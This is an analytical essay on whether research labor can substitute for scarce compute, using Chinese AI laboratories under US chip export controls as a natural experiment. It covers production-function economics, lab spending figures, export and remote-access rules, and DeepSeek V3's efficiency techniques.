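# Can research labor replace scarce compute? Evidence from Chinese AI laboratories under chip export controls

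## How research labor and compute combine, and what a natural experiment can show

Building a large AI model takes an enormous amount of processing work, called compute. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that do this work best, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese developers have kept releasing models close to the best American ones. The most famous case is DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out within months of o1, the first model that the American company OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

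They have done so with far fewer resources. In 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The comparison comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organization that gathers data on AI companies.

Some observers read this as a test of whether skilled people can make up for missing chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on AI policy, cites DeepSeek's use of export-restricted chips as a demonstration that better algorithms can overcome hardware limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) makes the milder claim that Chinese firms innovated under constraint with compliant chips, better software and models that needed less compute.

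The economic question is how far research labor (the work of researchers and engineers) can replace compute. The answer affects how much the export controls can achieve. It also affects a higher-stakes forecast of whether AI systems that did AI research themselves would soon run short of compute to test their ideas.

### What laboratories do with compute

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP, the additions and multiplications that chips perform), hours of chip time, or money. A laboratory uses it in three ways. Experiment compute covers tests of new ideas, failed runs, artificial training data and models that the company never releases. The final training run produces the released model. Serving compute, also called inference, runs that model for users.

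OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, Epoch AI estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Epoch AI started from figures that OpenAI had shown to investors and that journalists later saw: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, and Epoch AI took this to mean about $2 billion in 2024 itself. Nobody outside the company knows where it draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI added the two together and estimated the cost of the final runs separately. The investor figures included projections for the last quarter of the year, so all of these amounts are approximate.

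Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which disclosed their development spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for about 23 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. The final runs' share of computing operations was probably larger, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

The compute used in a final training run can even fall while the total used in development grows. GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development probably took more in total, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. That inference is based on OpenAI's projected development spending, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI was under no export controls, so a small final run is weak evidence of a small total compute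 budget, in China or elsewhere.

The amount of compute a final training run needs depends on the methods used. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has risen fourfold. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Researchers often express the same idea as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. With a fourfold gain, 10^24 operations achieve as much as 4 × 10^24 did with the old method.

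The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading here because much of the gain may come from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so no single multiplier describes them.

### Two claims about substitution

"Labor can replace compute" has two meanings, and people debating DeepSeek switch between them. It can mean that better algorithms let a laboratory produce a model of a given quality with less compute in the final training run. It can also mean that more or better researchers find those algorithms with fewer experiments.

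The record since GPT-2 leaves little doubt that training has become cheaper, but it is much harder to establish that discovering new methods has. As *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes at the outset, a limit on compute may slow algorithmic progress itself, because researchers have to run experiments to develop a new method and check that it works. For some innovations, they have to train large models before they can tell whether the method is worthwhile.

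Labor might still plausibly substitute for experiments in several ways. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that a larger or more skilled staff could design tests more carefully, choose better which ideas deserve chips, and use small runs to prepare for large ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds that researchers can stop a hopeless run early. Skeptics answer that researchers must eventually test an idea at full scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson argues that much of the dispute depends on whether the improvements that matter carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, a patient team with few chips can make substantial progress.

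DeepSeek's models are direct evidence only about cheaper training. The cost of a final run reflects what the finished recipe needs, but not how many recipes the team tried. Two laboratories could publish the same efficient model with the same final-run cost, one after a large and gifted staff ran thirty small tests and the other after a handful of engineers did ten thousand runs. Only the first would be an example of labor replacing compute. If a third laboratory took the method from a competitor's paper, its model would not be evidence about discovery.

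MiniMax and Zhipu AI both spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The available budget figures therefore do not suggest that the Chinese companies have learned to do without experiments.

### The production function

Economists describe trade-offs like this one with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu use the form with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

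F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort. K is research compute, which here means experiment compute. L is cognitive labor, whether people or AI systems supply it. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labor, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

σ has a concrete meaning. A firm that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible changes its mix of inputs when prices move, and σ is the percentage change in its ratio of compute to labor when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. Suppose salaries double relative to the price of compute. At σ = 2 the firm ends up with four times as much compute per researcher, at σ = 0.5 with only about 1.4 times as much. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below. At exactly 1 the formula divides by zero,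 and K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas function, takes its place.

In Whitfill and Wu's account, effective effort F determines how fast algorithmic efficiency A improves, through the equation Ȧ = θA^φF^λ. Ȧ is the rate of improvement and θ is a scaling factor. The exponent φ captures whether proportional gains get easier to find as efficiency rises (φ above 1) or harder (φ below 1), and λ, which is at most 1, reflects the penalty for many people working in parallel. Losing half its effective effort therefore slows the improvement of a laboratory's methods rather than halving the quality of its models, and the damage takes time to show.

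Suppose γ = 0.5, K, L and F all start at 1, and compute is cut to a tenth. At σ = 2, keeping F at 1 requires 0.5√0.1 + 0.5√L = 1, so L must rise to about 2.8. At σ = 1, the condition is √(0.1 × L) = 1, so L must rise to 10. At σ = 0.5, the function simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L), which becomes 2/(10 + 1/L) after the cut, so F cannot exceed 0.2 however large L becomes.

| σ | Output after the cut, same labor | Output with labor doubled | Output with ten times the labor | Labor that restores the old output |
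|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 3.02 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | no amount |

With σ at 0.5, hiring ten times as many researchers raises output from 0.18 to just under 0.20, a gain too small to justify the payroll.

Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling of this kind, equal to K × γ^(σ/(σ−1)), but the ceiling may be above the old level of output. With these weights, enough extra labor can offset a tenfold cut in compute unless σ is below about 0.77. At σ = 0.85, the model requires roughly fifty times the labor, which is not a realistic hiring plan.

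The CES function is an approximation for modest changes, and it gives implausible results at extremes. At σ = 2, four times the labor would make up for having no compute at all, but it is implausible that a laboratory could learn how a network trains without training one. (Forethought points out that an unlimited supply of AI workers could do a network's arithmetic in their heads, but grants that this is not feasible.) Forethought also notes that estimates for other industries often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. A tenfold cut is therefore already a long extrapolation. The function also treats all researchers as alike, although claims about DeepSeek are often about exceptional talent. Finally, it describes a single moment. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, an essay on the same debate, objects that CES cannot represent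 how ideas found this year make the same chips more productive next year.

Whitfill and Wu also try a version that replaces K with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, E = x × K_res/K_tra. K_res is research compute, K_tra is training compute, and x reflects how well small tests predict large ones. If a run a thousandth of the size is good enough, x is 1,000. If a laboratory's research and training compute both fall to a tenth, it can run as many relevant experiments as before. The shortage limits it only when it tries to match the frontier's scale. The choice of version matters because the two give estimates of σ on opposite sides of 1.

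### Why forecasters of automated research care about σ

Much of the interest in σ comes from the prospect of AI systems that can do an AI researcher's job, rather than from China. L would then grow with the number of copies a company can run, possibly by factors of thousands, while its stock of chips would barely change in the short run. Better algorithms would let the company run more copies, which would find still better algorithms. Runaway progress of this kind on fixed hardware is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

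Whether the loop can produce explosive growth depends on σ. If σ is above 1, research effort keeps rising with L, and Whitfill and Wu show that growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they regard as possible. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, and growth becomes explosive only when φ alone exceeds 1. If φ did exceed 1, human researchers could have set off explosive growth without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

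Forethought calculates that with equal weights and σ = 0.5, an infinite staff of AI researchers could only double the pace of progress, while with σ at about 0.83 the ceiling would be a 32-fold increase. It considers the lower ceilings implausibly low and expects σ in AI research to be close to 1. Its best argument is probably that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier's scale count, and the compute these require does not fall relative to the frontier. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed to match.

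Cunningham and colleagues say that existing estimates of how well labor replaces experiment compute are inconclusive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds an intelligence explosion in 49 percent of his simulations, but the compute in his model is used to run the AI researchers. He acknowledges that the model leaves out a shortage of experiment compute.

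Chinese laboratories are of interest here because the CES function has constant returns to scale, so multiplying both inputs by any number multiplies F by the same number. It follows that F(K/10, L) = F(K, 10L)/10. A laboratory that loses nine-tenths of its compute and keeps its staff produces a tenth of what it would have produced with its original compute and ten times the staff. In both cases there is ten times as much labor per unit of compute as before. The output of a company short of chips today therefore indicates, on a smaller scale, what a company with many automated researchers would produce, provided that the function still holds at such a high ratio of labor to compute and that somebody can measure F, K and L.

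### What a natural experiment needs

A randomized trial would be the clean way to estimate σ. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose randomly allocating compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each one innovates. Cunningham and colleagues would randomize both the labor and the experiment compute each team receives. They concede that this is expensive, and suggest replacing the human staff with AI agents or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

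In a natural experiment, an outside event takes the place of random assignment. The export controls look like a good candidate because American officials decided how many chips Chinese companies could buy, independently of the companies' research plans. However, an outside event alone is not enough to support a causal inference.

The natural experiment requires a real restriction on compute and a measurement of its size. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Chinese firms stockpiled chips and found workarounds through cloud services. This undercuts its use of DeepSeek as a demonstration, because a company's models cannot show how to do without compute to the extent that the company kept it. The size of the cut matters because it determines how much labor is needed to offset it. At σ = 1 and with equal weights, a tenfold cut takes ten times the labor to offset, and a threefold cut takes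 three times.

A natural experiment also needs a comparison group that the restriction did not affect. American laboratories are the obvious choice, but a poor one because they differ from Chinese laboratories in pay, customers and access to capital. They have also been expanding their compute. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. American growth would therefore have created some of the gap between the two groups even without export controls. The right comparison would be the same Chinese laboratories without the controls, which nobody can observe.

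The two groups of laboratories also should not influence each other. If the restricted laboratories read the unrestricted ones' papers, hire their staff or train on their models' outputs, their results depend partly on experiments run on the unrestricted laboratories' chips. This makes compute look less important than it is, just as a drug would look less effective than it is if the treated patients in a trial shared their tablets with the control group.

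Finally, researchers have to choose cases for reasons unrelated to how they turned out. DeepSeek gets attention because it succeeded. If twenty laboratories face the same shortage and one of them thrives, researchers who study only that one will conclude that shortages do little harm. This selection effect would make σ look high whatever its true value.

### The apparent efficiency advantage

Arguments about DeepSeek usually rest on the apparent efficiency advantage, which is a frontier laboratory's compute divided by the compute a Chinese laboratory declares for a model of equal capability. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and about 4 × 10^25 for o1, so the apparent advantage is about tenfold.

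Both sides of that division may be unreliable. Epoch AI calls its number for o1 speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on an earlier model, GPT-4o, and added relatively little compute afterwards. "Equal capability" means similar scores on some benchmarks, and a developer can tune a model to do well on benchmarks and less well elsewhere. The result also depends on which rival is chosen. Epoch AI thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so almost any laboratory would look efficient in comparison. The worst error is to compare one laboratory's final training run with another's whole development budget, which, going by OpenAI's accounts for 2024, would by itself produce an apparent tenfold advantage.

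Suppose the ratio survives all this. Superior engineering is one explanation of it, and there are several others.

Ordinary progress over time can reduce the compute a laboratory needs. If efficiency triples across the field in a year, a laboratory that trains its model six months after a rival needs about 1.7 times less compute for the same result, even if it is no better than the rest of the field.

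Undeclared compute makes the denominator too small. A company may not disclose some of its chips, for legal or commercial reasons, or may leave some training stages out of its count.

A laboratory can also gain capability from the work of those ahead of it. Epoch AI distinguishes between copying a frontier laboratory's methods and training on its models' outputs, which is loosely called distillation. Either route spares the follower experiments and a large training run that the frontier laboratory has already paid for. With nobody ahead of it, the follower would have to pay for them itself. In Epoch AI's view, copying and distillation mainly help a laboratory catch up, and only faster innovation of its own could take it into the lead.

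Epoch AI suggests that laboratories short of compute have reason to gamble on risky ideas that would save a lot of it, while those with very large runs tend to stay with proven methods because a failure would waste much more. If many compute-poor laboratories gamble, a few will succeed by luck, and their models will look like the product of unusual skill.

These factors multiply, so several modest ones can account for most of a large ratio. In an invented example, six months of ordinary progress contributes a factor of 1.7, declaring only two-thirds of the compute used contributes 1.5, and borrowing, which halves the compute needed, contributes 2. Their product is 5.1, so if the apparent advantage is tenfold, a factor of a little under 2 remains for engineering and luck. That remainder would be evidence only that training took less compute. Estimating σ would also require knowing how many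 experiments and how many people the company used to find its methods.

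## What the chip controls restricted and how large the compute gap became

The treatment in this natural experiment is a series of American rules whose strength has varied. At first Chinese laboratories could lawfully buy chips almost as good as the best American ones. Later they could buy only much weaker chips, but could still rent the best ones abroad. What we can learn about scarcity from a Chinese model therefore depends on when and how its developer got access to the chips used to train it.

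### The rules on selling chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released the first rule on October 7, 2022. The rule covered finished AI chips and, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), also limited China's ability to develop and produce certain semiconductors and the equipment for making them.

The rule required a license for an AI chip only if it crossed two thresholds, one for processing speed and one, set at 600 gigabytes per second, for the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. The H100, the newest chip from the American designer Nvidia, crossed both. Nvidia then made a version for China, the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 in the number formats that AI uses but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes per second, less than half the H100's rate.

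Slow links matter because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which constantly send each other intermediate results. Programmers can cut that traffic, or schedule it so that the chips keep calculating while data is in transit. Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers, wrote in January 2025 that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes.

BIS took a year to ban the H800. According to Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), officials noticed their mistake within a month, but Nvidia could keep selling the chip until October 2023. The new rule dropped the threshold for data exchange and judged chips by their processing performance, in total and relative to their area. To prevent circumvention, it also covered controlled chips shipped anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, as the trade-law firm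 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained when the rule came out.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was a much bigger step down. Regulators measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 and the H20's is just under 2,400, the 6.7-fold difference that RAND reports. But the H20's memory is at least as fast as the H100's, and memory speed often limits how fast a model generates text. Heim and Huang point out that this helps with serving users, producing artificial training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. A laboratory with only H20s would be held back most in the long first stage of training, and less in the later stage that turns a base model into a reasoning model like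 R1.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

Much the same happened with the H200, which has the processing power of the H100 and more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for licenses to sell it to China with case-by-case review. Sellers had to have an independent laboratory test every shipment and had to list remote users in China. This time Beijing was the obstacle. Press reports that month described customs officers turning H200s away and officials telling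 technology companies to buy them only when necessary. By November 2026 Nvidia had lost the Chinese domestic market, according to Business Standard, which drew on reporting by Nikkei Asia.

Beijing's reluctance caused part of the shortage, which makes American policy harder to judge. The cause matters less for estimating σ, because a laboratory that cannot get H200s has to work without them whichever government is responsible.

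### The rule on renting them

A company can also rent time on a chip it doesn't own. The October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention data centers that rent computing time to one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, and new data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

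The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, would have covered more of this trade, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That left some doubt about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could now buy chips, and BIS's guidance that they still needed licenses came only on May 31, 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) reported.

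In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the rental of compute. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if it knows the data center will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Online retailers and social media companies may still rent compute for their recommendation systems. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

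"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data center or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3, the 2024 base model for R1, on about 2,000 H800s, so a data center below the threshold could offer Chinese customers little more than a third of that computing power.

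The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Its text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it was published that day. News reports disagree about the effective date, and the Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* put it 90 days after publication. The 90 days are a separate grace period for data centers that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. These data centers have until about February 17, 2027 to obtain a license, or they risk losing access to further chips.

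BIS also maintains that exporting chips for this kind of renting had been illegal since 2023, but Morrison Foerster calls that position contestable. Either way, Chinese laboratories rented chips on a large scale. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by Business Standard, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Chinese models released up to the autumn of 2026 therefore date from a time when laboratories could still rent the best chips.

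### The delay argument

Heim and Huang argued a week after R1's release that the chip controls had hardly begun, while many commentators were citing the model as proof that the controls had failed. V3 ran on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek had also built a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, before there were any restrictions.

A company keeps the chips it already owns when new sales are banned. Suppose two laboratories each have 10,000 chips when a ban begins, and the one outside China triples its stock every year. The Chinese laboratory can do as much computing as before, but its competitor has three times as many chips after one year and nine times as many after two. Heim and Huang expected the shortage to show when Chinese data centers needed replacing or expanding, particularly if new models took 100,000 chips to train. They also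 expected the controls to hurt the industry as a whole more than any single training run. AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute to serve users, so a country short of chips can still train one good model but has trouble offering it to hundreds of millions of people.

The second part of Heim and Huang's argument bears more directly on σ. DeepSeek may have needed plenty of compute to learn, by trial and error, how to use less of it. If so, V3's cheap final run depended on chips the company had bought earlier, and a laboratory short of compute from the start might never have found the same methods. They consider this explanation likely but have no record of DeepSeek's experiments to prove it.

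Heim and Huang also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said before V3 came out that Chinese developers needed four times the compute for comparable results. He attributed a factor of two to weaker training methods and another factor of two to getting less out of their data. Taken literally, his statement describes a shortage of efficiency, though Heim and Huang present it as a shortage of compute. People later admired DeepSeek for its efficiency.

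Heim and Huang are clearly right about the dates. V3 shows what a good team could do with fast chips and slow links between them, which is a much milder handicap than a tenfold cut in compute. But the delay argument can be used to dismiss any Chinese success as having come too soon, so it needs a date by which the controls should have had an effect. Three years have passed since October 2023, which is long enough for a lack of new chips to affect a laboratory. However, H20 sales and foreign rentals eased the shortage during those years.

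Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published in the same month, draws the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. According to this account, American engineers with abundant chips feel little pressure to economize, while Chinese engineers could not get ahead just by adding hardware, so they had to find cheaper ways to train. The controls may have sped up Chinese progress instead of slowing it.

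This has the same timing problem. If the restrictions were loose when DeepSeek was buying its hardware, they cannot have forced much ingenuity either. They plausibly put some pressure on DeepSeek, which could not lawfully add more H800s in the year before it released V3 in December 2024. It may also have economized because it expected tighter rules. But Brookings has no evidence of what the same engineers would have done with more chips.

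Lin and Heim reply that American companies cut their computing costs too, and that scarcity leaves fewer chips for experiments. They add that if a lack of compute made for better innovation, small startups would lead the field. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because scarcity could make a company more efficient and still leave it behind. (Heim is also an author of the delay argument, so the two pieces are not independent opinions.)

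Even if Brookings is right about the incentive, labor may not replace compute easily. Firms economize on an input that becomes expensive whenever σ is above zero, even if σ is so low that no amount of hiring would make up for a tenfold cut. Brookings does not measure the outcome that matters, which is how much research the company gets done afterwards.

### Measuring the gap

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gathered public data on more than 500 systems, found that the United States hosted about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. These shares are based on where the machines are, not who uses them, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards neither country's share.

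The gap between individual sites is larger. Horinger, a data center in Inner Mongolia filled with Huawei's Ascend chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has the most of any AI data center in the world, according to a November 2026 report summarized on Epoch AI's *Publications* page. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and its power supply at 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

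Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times the computing of Huawei's site but less than six times the power. It gets roughly 2.6 times as much computing from each megawatt, mostly because its chips are better. American policy contributes fairly directly to this difference by keeping the best Nvidia chips from Chinese buyers and advanced manufacturing equipment from Chinese chipmakers. The difference in size is harder to attribute. Huawei may have lacked the chips, money or customers for a larger site.

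The production function uses the compute of a single laboratory, and company accounts come closest to measuring it. Epoch AI has published the figures behind Anthropic's more than tenfold lead over MiniMax and Z.ai in compute spending. They cover the whole year for Anthropic, nine months for MiniMax and six months for Z.ai, so the table scales the latter two to a full year.

| Millions of dollars, 2025 at an annual rate | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
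|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 71 | 54 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 419 | 624 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 189 | 366 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 51 | 18 |
| Compute as a share of total spending | 70% | 57% | 62% |

Scaled this way, Anthropic's compute spending was about 11 times that of the two Chinese companies combined. Much of the difference came from serving Anthropic's much larger customer base. Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax on research and training, the part that matters for σ.

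These ratios are rough. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its own projections near the end of the year, while the Chinese figures come from the companies' stock-market filings. If MiniMax and Z.ai increased their spending during 2025, scaling up their early months to a full year understates their total and overstates the gap. But comparing spending may also understate the gap in computing, because a Chinese company that pays more for each hour of chip time gets less computing for the same money.

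American labs have also kept expanding their compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a Chinese competitor that doubled its compute every year would still see the gap double annually.

### Money as a rival explanation

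Most of the 11-fold gap exists because MiniMax and Z.ai had less money to spend, so the full gap can't be attributed to the chip controls. Anthropic's total spending was about nine times theirs combined. If both companies had devoted 70 percent of their spending to compute, as Anthropic did, the gap would still have been about ninefold.

Their budgets are small because they earn little revenue, as the table's first row shows. Anthropic earned about 36 times as much as the two companies together, but still spent more than twice what it earned. MiniMax spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai nearly twelve times, so investors were already covering most of their costs. Even China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an October 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

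Export controls restrict a laboratory's chips but leave it free to hire, so a laboratory that they really constrain should end up with an unusually large amount of labor for its compute. A laboratory with a small budget hires fewer people and also rents fewer chips, so its ratio of labor to compute need not change much. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well labor replaces compute.

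The accounts show a modest shift of that kind. For each dollar spent on everything other than compute, Anthropic spent $2.34 on compute, and the two Chinese companies together spent $1.49. These ratios differ by a factor of about 1.6, far less than 11. Salaries are lower in China, so compute per researcher differs by more than that, but the figures still look more like those of small companies than those of rich companies that could not get chips.

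Economists call the value to a firm of one more unit of a rationed input its shadow price. A laboratory that can rent as many chips as it likes keeps renting until another hour of compute is worth no more than the rent. Its shadow price then equals the market price, and its use of compute reflects its budget. If the controls hold it below the amount it would choose, the shadow price rises above the market price, and the difference shows how severe the rationing is. Nobody has published such a measurement for a Chinese laboratory, but the difference was probably smaller than the text of the export rules suggests while large-scale renting in Southeast Asia was possible.

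DeepSeek may be an exception. Heim and Huang quote Liang as saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." His claim is more credible because he said in the same interview that he had no short-term plans to raise money. If he was right, DeepSeek is closer than MiniMax or Z.ai to the experiment economists want, but it doesn't publish accounts that would allow the same comparison.

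The controls may themselves have kept Chinese budgets small, because a company without enough chips serves fewer customers, earns less and looks less attractive to investors. Heim and Huang list limited company growth among the effects they expected. The size of this effect is unknown, but it cannot explain the whole difference in budgets, because American companies also had a richer home market for software and investors willing to cover enormous losses.

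Money will also buy less compute from now on. Domestic chips cannot fill the gap soon because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and that the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The November 2026 rule also closes off most large-scale renting, so a well-funded Chinese laboratory in 2027 would be a much better test of the effects of scarce compute than any laboratory was in 2024 or 2025.

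## How DeepSeek cut the compute its models needed

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in less than two months. By a common rule of thumb, the run took less than a tenth of the operations that the American company Meta had used a few months earlier to train its open model Llama 3.1 405B. Llama scored lower overall than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests.

Some of V3's techniques get around the H800's slow links, while others save arithmetic, memory or the cost of serving users. The controls plausibly caused only the workarounds for slow links, because a laboratory with all the H100s it wanted would have had the same reasons to save arithmetic and memory. Scarcity may still have pushed DeepSeek to work harder on all of these techniques, as Brookings argued, but the techniques alone are not evidence of that.

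### Savings that any laboratory would want

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It processes them with its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. An ordinary "dense" model like Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about twice as much arithmetic per token.

A mixture-of-experts model breaks that link. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a typical layer in V3 has 256 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. The layer scores the 256 experts for each token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher-scoring experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but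 uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, about 5.5 percent. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that V2, DeepSeek's previous model, used 21 billion out of 236 billion, about 9 percent. (All of these researchers work at DeepSeek.)

Training tends to favor a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Laboratories usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bias that affects which eight experts are chosen but not how heavily their outputs are weighted. After every training step, the software adjusts these biases so that overloaded experts are less likely to be chosen and underused ones more likely.

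Mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic a model requires, which is a concern for every laboratory. DeepSeek did not invent it. In its V3 report, DeepSeek compares the model's design with GShard, a mixture-of-experts system from 2021, and describes its own contribution as using smaller experts and making some of them shared.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory. A language model generates each new token using information from all the earlier ones, through a process called attention. Each earlier token has a key, which is used to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries its content. The chip keeps these in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recalculating them at every step. Each layer of V3 runs 128 attention calculations in parallel, each with its own key and value of 128 numbers apiece for every token. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768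 numbers per token in every layer.

V3 stores a compressed version instead. If h is the layer's internal description of a token, the model calculates a much shorter list of numbers, c, and recovers the keys k and values v from it when it needs them:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

The model learns the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ during training, so it learns to compress in a way that keeps what attention needs. In V3, c has 512 numbers, and another 64 carry information about the token's position. Each layer therefore stores 576 numbers per token instead of 32,768. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, this comes to about 70 kilobytes per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues report. They give 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, although Llama already saves memory by sharing the same keys and values across several comparisons. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes of cache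 and Llama about 52.

A smaller cache lets each chip serve more users at once, which helps American labs as much as Chinese ones. The H800 has as much memory as the H100, so the export rules did not create the memory constraint that a smaller cache eases.

Multi-token prediction also makes a model cheaper to serve. Most models learn to predict only the next token, but V3 has a small extra module that also predicts the one after it. This gives the model more to learn from each passage, and DeepSeek found that it improved test scores. When V3 is serving users, the module's prediction can act as a draft for the main model to check. The prediction is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, so V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast.

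DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number takes and in theory doubles the speed of multiplication. Engineers already used short number formats to run finished models, but rounding errors can ruin training. Zhao and colleagues claim that no open large model before V3 had been trained with 8-bit numbers.

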